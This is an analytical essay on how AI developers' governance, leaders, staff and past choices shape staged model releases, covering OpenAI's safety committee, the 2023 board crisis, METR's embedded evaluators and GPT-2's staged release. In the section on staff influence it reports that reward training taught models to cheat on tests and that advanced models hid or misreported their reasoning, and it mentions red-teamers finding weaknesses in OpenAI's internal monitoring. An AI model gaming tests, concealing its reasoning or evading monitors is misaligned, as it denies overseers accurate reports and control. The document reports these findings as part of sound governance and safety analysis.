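The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept OpenAI's new structure, and they made the committee part of their terms. Delaware's terms let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This kind of authority suits staged deployment best, because the committee can name a condition and hold the model until the company meets it.

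The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press interview with the committee's chair, provides evidence on the other two conditions. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the for-profit board, though he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see its information on safety decisions. OpenAI promised the two states that safety decisions would come before financial ones, and Altman left the committee in 2024. However, the other three members sit on the for-profit board, so most of the committee shares responsibility for the business whose products it might delay.

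OpenAI has more formal power to hold back a release than Anthropic does, because its committee can hold a particular model, while Anthropic's trust can only change who sits on the board. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos with partners for much longer than OpenAI kept Astra. This is the opposite of what would be expected if formal power over releases were the main predictor, though one pair of launches can't settle the matter.

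### Meta, Google and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in 2025, a leadership team reviews a model's remaining risks and then approves the release or asks for more work. That team ultimately answers to Zuckerberg, and nobody who disagreed with him about a release could overrule him. Activist shareholders have challenged Meta on other subjects. The Straits Times reports that they raised children's safety issues at its annual meetings for years, and that Meta resisted them before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over such issues.

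Founder control makes a company's behaviour depend on one person, who may be cautious or hasty. Zuckerberg could hold back a Meta model for a year and no investor could stop him, so an observer can predict little from Meta's governance without knowing what he wants. The same is probably true of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, where the recent share offering concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns the review of dangerous models to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. Senior staff sit on these councils, so the councils are likely to hear about problems early. But the members work for the management whose launches they review, and management can presumably overrule or reorganise the councils. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a legal structure with more autonomy, and the Wall Street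 Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The councils therefore seem well informed but not very independent, with only as much authority as Google's executives allow.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors tested their authority by dismissing Altman, though not over a particular release. They said that he "was not consistently candid" with them and that this made it harder for them to do their job. The board had unusual freedom to act. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that Altman had helped design a structure in which the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

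Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many held equity in OpenAI, which was then worth more than $80 billion. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. OpenAI reinstated him, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

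The directors' complaint was largely about the information they were given. Helen Toner, who lost her seat, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are compatible, because a board can lose trust in its source of information without objecting to any particular product.

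The crisis matters for staged deployment because it shows how formal authority can fail. The directors met the usual test of independence, since they had no shares to lose. But the company depended on its staff and Microsoft's computing power, and a board in that position can win a vote and still lose both. Holding one model back for six weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff might well accept it. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence against ordinary powers to delay a release than against boards' power to remove leaders.

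That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. But Anthropic also depends on its staff and on computing power it rents from Amazon and Google, which are large investors. The trust could face the same threat if it removed Dario Amodei's allies from the board.

### The Deployment Safety Board

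OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board with the task that the governance hypothesis describes, which was to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

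The test in India was a limited release, so it may have looked like staged deployment to outsiders, but it went ahead without the approval that was supposed to come first. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. If he is right, the board had formal authority but did not use it.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee told one of them about it in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. She also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. These incidents came before the crisis and help explain why the directors had stopped trusting what they were told.

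A company could fix this with fairly little effort by requiring engineers to check for a recorded approval before they switch a model on. The committee would then not have to rely on someone remembering to tell it.

### Has anyone overruled management?

No case has come to light in which a trust, board or committee delayed an AI model against management's wishes. The well-known delays of 2026 all look like management decisions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her at length without mentioning Kolter's committee. She described a trade-off in which the model gave up less often than earlier models when a task got difficult but strayed further out of scope.

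*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Managers with the authority to act on them did so, and the formal committee may have played no part. At Anthropic, Amodei himself announced November's six-week training delay and said that no specific incident had prompted it, WPXI reported. Nothing suggests that the trust or the safety and risk committee asked for the delay.

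The silence about whether these powers have been used is weak evidence that they are useless. When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether his committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. A company also has little reason to announce that its directors overruled its chief executive. A veto can also affect releases without being used. If managers expect the committee to refuse a risky launch, they may add a partner stage before they ask for approval, and the committee will then approve everything it reviews.

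A public record with no vetoes is weak evidence that a committee's powers work, because a committee that managers respect and one that they ignore could both leave such a record. Outsiders could distinguish the two if companies published, even months later, which releases a committee had reviewed and what conditions it had set. They would also learn more from the board committees promised in the White House accord if companies published this information about them.

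### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators was partly an answer to this problem, because outsiders would learn what was happening inside the company and could tell the public. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

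Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose and invited.

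Publication rights were hard to negotiate. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open in later talks. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access, which thezvi still considers less than Anthropic promised. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

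METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before it had desks at the company. The earliest review on METR's list, from October 2025, covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw an unredacted copy of the report, read a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. By May 2026, METR was openly disagreeing with the company. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

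For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably caused most of the increase. According to a post by McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the project began before the embedded evaluators' programme and is separate from it.

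Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risk that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, because the same details are commercially valuable. Readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

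The access did expose a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy attaches consequences to such speed-ups. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has already been crossed. That is her own reading, and Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis.

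Other companies have allowed less. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. In October, METR listed a project at OpenAI in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses. This work is useful, but it is a short test of one system, and the testers do not follow OpenAI's decisions from week to week.

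Embedded evaluators thus have plenty of information and fair independence, but no authority to delay a release. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they do give it access and free use of their models, and a company could decline to invite it back. If a developer told its evaluators beforehand which results would allow the next stage, they could report afterwards whether those results had come in. That would settle whether the company waited for evidence before it widened access, which outsiders usually cannot determine. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such an arrangement for a release.

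### Did cautious founders choose cautious structures?

The main objection to the governance hypothesis is that the structure may be a result of the founders' caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first, and they then gave up future control of their board to outsiders, a remarkable step, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* noted in 2023. People who would do that would probably also have held Mythos back if they had run an ordinary corporation. In that case the trust would predict Anthropic's caution without causing any of it.

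OpenAI's history supports a version of the objection. Its governing documents stayed in place after many of the people who believed in them left, but those people's priorities did not. Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter, which commits the company to developing AI safely, and later founded a rival with a different structure. OpenAI kept the charter and the nonprofit board after he left. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had led much of OpenAI's safety research, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

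Governance structure may matter most when leaders and pressures change, and a company whose founders are still in charge has hardly tested it. Anthropic has planned for that change. When most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the trust will keep its power over the majority of the board, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover difficult. The trust may be nearly redundant under the present founders, but a future chief executive who cared only about sales would have to deal with directors the trustees had chosen.

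Comparing OpenAI's releases before and after its October 2025 agreement with regulators can't show whether its committee made the company more careful with Astra. The comparison partly avoids the selection problem, because regulators wrote the committee's powers into an agreement that OpenAI needed, so the choice was not purely the founders' own. If releases had become more cautious after the agreement while OpenAI's leaders, rivals and models stayed the same, the committee would be a plausible cause. But OpenAI's models crossed from High to Critical in cybersecurity within a year, and Kolter says the agreement largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

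## Leaders and staff

Managers, rather than boards or trustees, seem to have made the well-known decisions to delay models in 2026. Those managers' beliefs about the dangers of AI may therefore predict releases better than anyone's formal power to overrule them. The leadership hypothesis is that executives who think AI could cause a catastrophe stage more of their releases, and for longer, than less worried executives.

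Upper-echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984, holds that executives' experience and values influence their decisions. *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review from Newcastle University, explains the reasoning. A strategic situation contains more information than anyone can take in, so executives notice only some of it, analyse only some of what they notice, and interpret the result through their experience and values. Two chief executives with the same test results may therefore see different risks and make different decisions.

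Executives' beliefs matter only as far as executives have discretion, so they make little difference when the law or the company's finances leave a single option. Job pressure makes those beliefs matter more, because busy leaders take mental shortcuts and rely more on their own convictions. A leader's response to a worrying test result a few days before a launch should therefore reveal their beliefs quite clearly, provided they are free to delay.

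Research on other industries suggests that leaders matter a good deal. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) estimated that chief executives explain about 30% of the variation in American companies' social responsibility (what companies do for society beyond their legal duties). The comparison is useful because staged deployment is also mostly voluntary.

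The estimate of a leader's effect depends on what the leader is compared with. In an example from Wernicke and colleagues, three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12. Older methods compare the second with the average of all three, which is 9, and put her effect at one point. Wernicke and colleagues compare her with her predecessor and put it at five, so their method tends to attribute more to the leader.

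Neither method helps much with AI developers, because hardly any have changed leaders. Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, Musk has always controlled xAI, and Zuckerberg has always run Meta. OpenAI had other chief executives for only a few days, during the 2023 board crisis. Researchers therefore can't observe how a company's releases change under a new leader, but they can still compare leaders who faced similar pressure, or one leader's decisions over several years.

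Beliefs are also hard to measure. Upper-echelons researchers often use age, education and career history as substitutes, but with only half a dozen leaders, almost any such trait would seem to explain differences between them. AI executives talk about their fears in public, though they may exaggerate or understate them. Bloomberg Businessweek mentions sceptics who suspect that companies talk about danger to make their technology look powerful. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

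### Claude in 2022

Amodei had wide discretion in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic finished training the first Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 article for TIME, reported that the company then had about 50 employees and that Amodei knew the chatbot could make it famous. He decided to keep testing it internally, partly because he feared that releasing it would set off a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

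This comparison supports the leadership hypothesis fairly well. Two companies had similar products within a few months of each other, and no law or published safety framework required either to wait, but only one leader did. However, the companies were not under quite the same pressure. Some of Anthropic's earliest investors came from effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did, and they may have been unusually patient.

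CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treats Anthropic's decision to delay Claude as a costly signal. It describes four ways a signal can be costly. A public promise ties a company's hands, because breaking it damages the company's reputation. A company pays a sunk cost, such as a new testing facility, at the start, and an instalment cost later. It also pays a reducible cost at the start, but may recover some of the money. The paper classes Claude's delay as an instalment cost, since Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue without expecting to recover it through a larger market share. It considers OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 a less successful signal, because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

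Anthropic probably lost more by delaying Claude than Amodei expected when he made the decision. Perrigo says the delay likely cost the company billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei thinks Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. In the summer of 2022, nobody knew that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing products in history. The decision is good evidence that Amodei would give up some money for safety, but weaker evidence that he would knowingly give up billions.

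Anthropic restricted access to Claude for safety reasons, but a rival's launch seems to have influenced the end of the restriction more than any test result did, so this was not staged deployment in the strict sense. *Decoding Intentions* describes Anthropic as waiting until another company had released something similarly capable, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If Amodei's main worry was starting a race, ChatGPT's release removed his reason for waiting, whether or not Claude had become safer.

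Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other even though both would do better by cooperating. He said he wanted to change the incentives so that companies would not face this choice, which is the purpose of his race to the top.

His later decisions were less consistent. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. The critic considers this a broken commitment, but it is hard to check what impression people took from conversations.

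*Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. A week later the company dropped its promise to pause. There is no sign that Amodei became less afraid of AI between 2022 and 2026, but Anthropic acquired far more customers, investors and rivals. If his beliefs stayed the same, they can't explain changes in Anthropic's conduct, although they may explain why it remained more cautious than another company would have been in its position.

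### The warning before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei on Slack because they were concerned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help someone make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported this in May, noted that Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

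The company's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They worked on the problem in a hotel room with biosecurity consultants from Gryphon Scientific, and Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to work through the nights and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer.

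Anthropic's scaling policy required stronger safeguards if the model could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to make or use a biological weapon. Until the company had those safeguards, it would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was not that capable, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful". Hvylya reports that the hold lasted 10 days, which may include time before or after the tests.

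Amodei chose only how long to test, since the policy already covered what to do if the results were bad. A less worried chief executive might have accepted the 72-hour offer, so Amodei himself probably added a delay of several days. That effect is small, but a rushed test could have missed a real danger. The account comes largely from Amodei and makes him look good, although he would have had little reason to invent a warning that turned out to be mistaken.

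The episode was a delay for testing, not a staged deployment, but it shows a leader putting evidence ahead of a launch date, as staging also requires.

### Altman's case for frequent releases

Altman has also said for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he draws a different conclusion about releases. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay from February 2023, he argued for deploying a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each one, an approach known as iterative deployment. He argued that a gradual transition gives people, companies and governments time to see what AI can do, adapt to it and write rules, whereas everyone has to adjust at once if a company works in secret for years and then releases something far more powerful. He also argued that gradual deployment lets developers discover their mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low.

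The argument can support staged deployment, because if small steps are safer than large ones, releasing a system to a hundred organisations before the public is safer than releasing it to everyone at once. The first users also provide the kind of experience that Altman wants before the next step.

But the same argument can support releasing models sooner. Suppose a company's best model improves by 10 points a month on some test. If the company releases a model every month, the public has to adapt to 10 points at a time. If it releases nothing for six months, the next release is a jump of 60 points. Someone who worries about large jumps may therefore see a long delay as dangerous.

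The conflict is smaller if the company stages every model for the same length of time. If each monthly model spends two months with vetted partners, the public still gets improvements of 10 points a month, only two months late. Altman's argument is therefore weaker against regular staging than against withholding models for long, unpredictable periods.

William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, thought the company used this reasoning to excuse carelessness. He complained in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) of an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". His criticism applies to iterative deployment whenever a company releases first and looks for problems later. This may be the quickest way to learn when the product is a harmless chatbot, but patching a model later can't undo a successful attack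 on a hospital.

Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. When the company slowed Astra in August 2026, he wrote on X that it had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios. His stated view is consistent with both that slowdown and the general release of GPT-6.2 Astra on its first day in November. It is therefore not much use for predicting the next decision, unless he says in advance how much danger would make him wait.

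### Musk and Zuckerberg

A leader's fear of AI does not reliably lead to cautious releases. Musk, xAI's chief executive, compared building AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and in 2023 he signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language account of reporting by Axios, gives Musk's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as 20%. Amodei's estimate was 10–25%. Yet xAI released Grok 4 to paying customers in July 2025 without first publishing a safety report, though Musk had more freedom than almost any other chief executive to do otherwise.

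Musk says he is building AI because it is coming whether or not he does, and he would rather take part than watch. Amodei uses a similar argument to justify building frontier models at all. So a leader's estimate of the danger matters less for releases than whether the leader thinks waiting would reduce it. A leader who puts the risk of extinction at 20% has a reason to hurry if they believe a delay would only let a worse company take the lead, while one who puts it at 2% has a strong reason to wait if they think limiting a release to vetted partners for a month would halve the risk.

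Zuckerberg is a less clear exception. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but had also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Someone who knew only his view of a slowdown would have expected Meta to release the model on time.

His two positions are compatible, because someone can think that companies should decide when to delay. The Muse delay helped his argument, since it suggested that companies would be careful without a general slowdown. He therefore had a reason to mention the delay, and his statement is better evidence about his politics than about why Meta waited. To show that safety caused the delay, Meta would need to say what it found and what it changed before the release.

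Leaders' reputations can also mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra, while Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic then had no plan to release a different, internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Its leaders were more cautious about releasing that model than about continuing to develop others, and ranking companies by overall caution would hide this difference.

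### How staff can influence a release

Employees often learn of a danger before the chief executive does, and the company can't build its next model without them. They can warn managers privately, threaten to leave, or raise their concerns publicly. Any of these could lead to a staged release even if the leaders were not especially worried.

Private warnings have the clearest effect. The Slack message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to more testing and a later launch, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. In both cases, employees gave evidence about a particular model to managers who could act on it. However, Amodei allowed more time than the Claude testers had asked for, so it would be misleading to call that case pressure. Successful warnings are also easier to find than failed ones, because when managers ignore a warning, the model comes out on schedule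 and outsiders may never hear that anyone objected.

A threat to leave works best when many people make it together, as OpenAI's employees showed during the 2023 board crisis, though they used it to bring back Altman, not to delay a release. Employees who own shares have mixed motives for demanding a delay, because they lose money if it lowers the company's value.

Coxon removed this conflict of interest by resigning two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up the equity was evidence that his beliefs were sincere. His post on X got more than 115 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. But Coxon was a relatively junior researcher, as KEYT reported, and Anthropic could do without him. Nobody has linked a change in any release to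 his departure.

Resignations can make a company less cautious, because the most worried people leave first. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, left in May 2024. By 2025 Anthropic had hired at least six prominent OpenAI researchers, some of whom had criticised their old employer over its safety commitments. Such moves by worried employees may widen the difference in caution between the two companies. They also make it harder to separate the influence of staff from that of leaders, since a leader known for caution attracts cautious staff, who then encourage more caution.

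Public letters let employees apply pressure without resigning. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. They said OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and several current employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers, and KEYT reported nearly 1,400.

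Fortune reported that the summer's training pauses were partly a response to the letter, though the hacking incidents may have been enough to cause them. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had changed how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely, and that researchers were very concerned. The incidents could have both led more people to sign the letter and made managers more willing to pause. The letter also did not ask companies to give any model to vetted users first.

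In November the disagreement turned to whether to release models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Training by reward had taught models to cheat on tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and some people wanted to stop training new ones.

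Keeping models inside the company permanently would restrict access without any later stages of release. Mills describes a version in which outsiders would get scientific or business products built on the models but never the full models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Some of the employees still feared that executives would put profits first.

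Six days after the article appeared, Amodei disclosed Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models. The article probably had little influence on the decision, since engineers are unlikely to have tested the misuse classifiers and found them inadequate in under a week. Employees may have influenced it by reporting the classifiers' failures to management. If so, the pause would resemble the Claude 3.7 Sonnet episode more than a response to public pressure, but Anthropic has not said who first proposed it.

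## Path dependence: how earlier release choices constrain later ones

Each release leaves a developer with systems, customers and promises that shape its later release decisions. A company that already vets its users can hold a model back for a month with little preparation, while one that has always published its weights would first have to build a service to offer the model to a few people. A company's earlier choices may therefore predict its later ones, even after the people who made the earlier choices have left or changed their minds.

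Social scientists use the term "path dependence" in two senses, as Pierson (2000) explains in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. In the broad sense, it means only that earlier events affect later outcomes. This is true of almost everything, including a company that has a bad experience and does the opposite next time. Pierson prefers a narrower sense, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because the benefits of continuing grow compared with the alternatives. Switching becomes harder over time.

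He illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the chance only to 50.5%. The mixture eventually settles, but nobody can predict at the start whether it will be mostly red or mostly black, because that depends on luck in the first few draws.

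In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur applied this reasoning to technology. In his model, buyers choose one after another between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. As an invented example, suppose that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to a buyer who prefers A, and that each adoption adds 0.5 to a technology's value. If chance puts B five adoptions ahead, B gains 2.5 on A, and even this buyer chooses B. Every later buyer does too, so B's lead keeps growing.

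*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) calls this outcome lock-in. The winning technology may be the worse one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. In the example, when B is five adoptions ahead, a subsidy of 1 for A would win back the buyers who prefer A, but when B is fifty ahead, the same subsidy would achieve nothing. If release policies work the same way, light pressure on a young company could change its policy more than heavy pressure would change an established company's.

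A company can repeat a release choice without being locked into it. Anthropic released a public Fable model and a restricted Mythos model in June 2026, and did the same in November. It may have repeated the arrangement because the danger and the market had not changed much. That would be persistence, since the June release would not have caused the November one. Path dependence requires that the June release made the same arrangement easier in November or the alternatives harder, perhaps because Anthropic already had a list of verified organisations. The best way to distinguish the two is to find a case in which the original reason for a practice disappeared, and see whether the practice continued.

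Path dependence also explains more when the early choice could easily have gone the other way. But if a company's first release was cautious because its founder feared AI, and that founder still runs the company, the same fear may also explain the later releases.

### What could make a release policy stick

Arthur identifies four sources of increasing returns, and each has a counterpart in AI releases. One is a high set-up cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme for vetting users costs $30 million to build and $2 million to run at each launch, and that a restricted stage saves the developer $10 million in expected losses each time. A developer expecting a single dangerous launch would not build the programme. A developer that already had one would use it, since it would spend $2 million to save $10 million. Two companies with equally dangerous models and equally worried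 leaders could therefore make different choices because only one had already built the programme.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations, as officials had asked. That probably made it a little easier to begin with vetted organisations again when it released Astra, though its original reason for building the programme may no longer apply.

Learning is another source of path dependence, because staff who have watched one restricted launch should be better at spotting misuse during the next. A third is coordination, where a choice becomes more valuable as others adapt to it. Programmers who build products on a hosted model need the developer to keep running it, while those who download weights write tools for modifying them and want the next model's weights too. Both groups will resist a change. Employees can also resist, since researchers who joined a company to publish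 may not want to work on models it keeps to itself.

Arthur's remaining source is expectations. If a company promises open models, outsiders invest on the assumption that more will follow, and stopping would disappoint them. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with no obvious loss of customers, so promises are probably the weakest of these constraints.

A company cannot recall published weights, but publishing them limits its control only over that model and whatever people build from it. It can still keep its next model on its own servers, although it gains less from doing so if that model is hardly more dangerous than the one people have already downloaded.

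Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In a critique that Pierson discusses, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that investors will pay the short-term cost of switching to a better option if they can keep the long-term gains. By this logic, a far-sighted developer in the vetting example would build the programme even from scratch if it expected at least four dangerous launches, since it would save $8 million on each. Pierson replies that this reasoning fails when many of the gains go to outsiders, and that it has little relevance to institutions, since nobody can patent one or raise venture capital to profit from it.

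Lock-in to earlier release practices should be stronger across the AI research field than inside a single company. A developer that changes its own release policy bears most of the downsides and gets many of the benefits, so it should be able to switch when switching is worthwhile. No single laboratory can change the publishing habits of the whole field, and most of the benefit of changing them would go to others.

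### GPT-2 and the norm of open publication

OpenAI challenged the field's publishing habits in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 in stages. The most detailed account is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. At the time, researchers expected one another to publish their software along with their papers. Shared software made the next project easier for everyone, and a researcher's career depended on publications. The habit therefore became more rewarding as more people followed it, and those who broke it were penalized. One interviewee, Connor Leahy, summed up the norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

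OpenAI's staff had two reasons for breaking the norm. First, the model wrote convincing false news, and a senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Second, staff wanted to change the norm while the stakes were low, so that the change would influence later releases. Cameron thought that unless the field started practising restraint, it would not be ready in five years, when restraint would matter a great deal.

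Chance affected the timing of the decision to withhold GPT-2. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and mentioned realistic long articles as a possible use. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted to shape the discussion before it did. If Google had published a similar text generator first, withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little.

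OpenAI announced the model in February and released the smallest version, with 117 million parameters. In May it explained that the larger ones would follow in stages, so that people had time to study each version and its effects on society. Other groups were soon publishing similar models:

| Date (2019) | Who published | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
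| Between February and August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 345 million |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, with code for training larger ones |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | A copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, a similar model with 1.6 billion |
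| September | The Grover team | The largest Grover |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion |

Holding back the largest version could prevent misuse only until someone else published an equivalent, and many groups could have published one. The methods were already public, the training text came from the internet, and the computing power cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at one leading conference the following year. More than half of those papers came entirely from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

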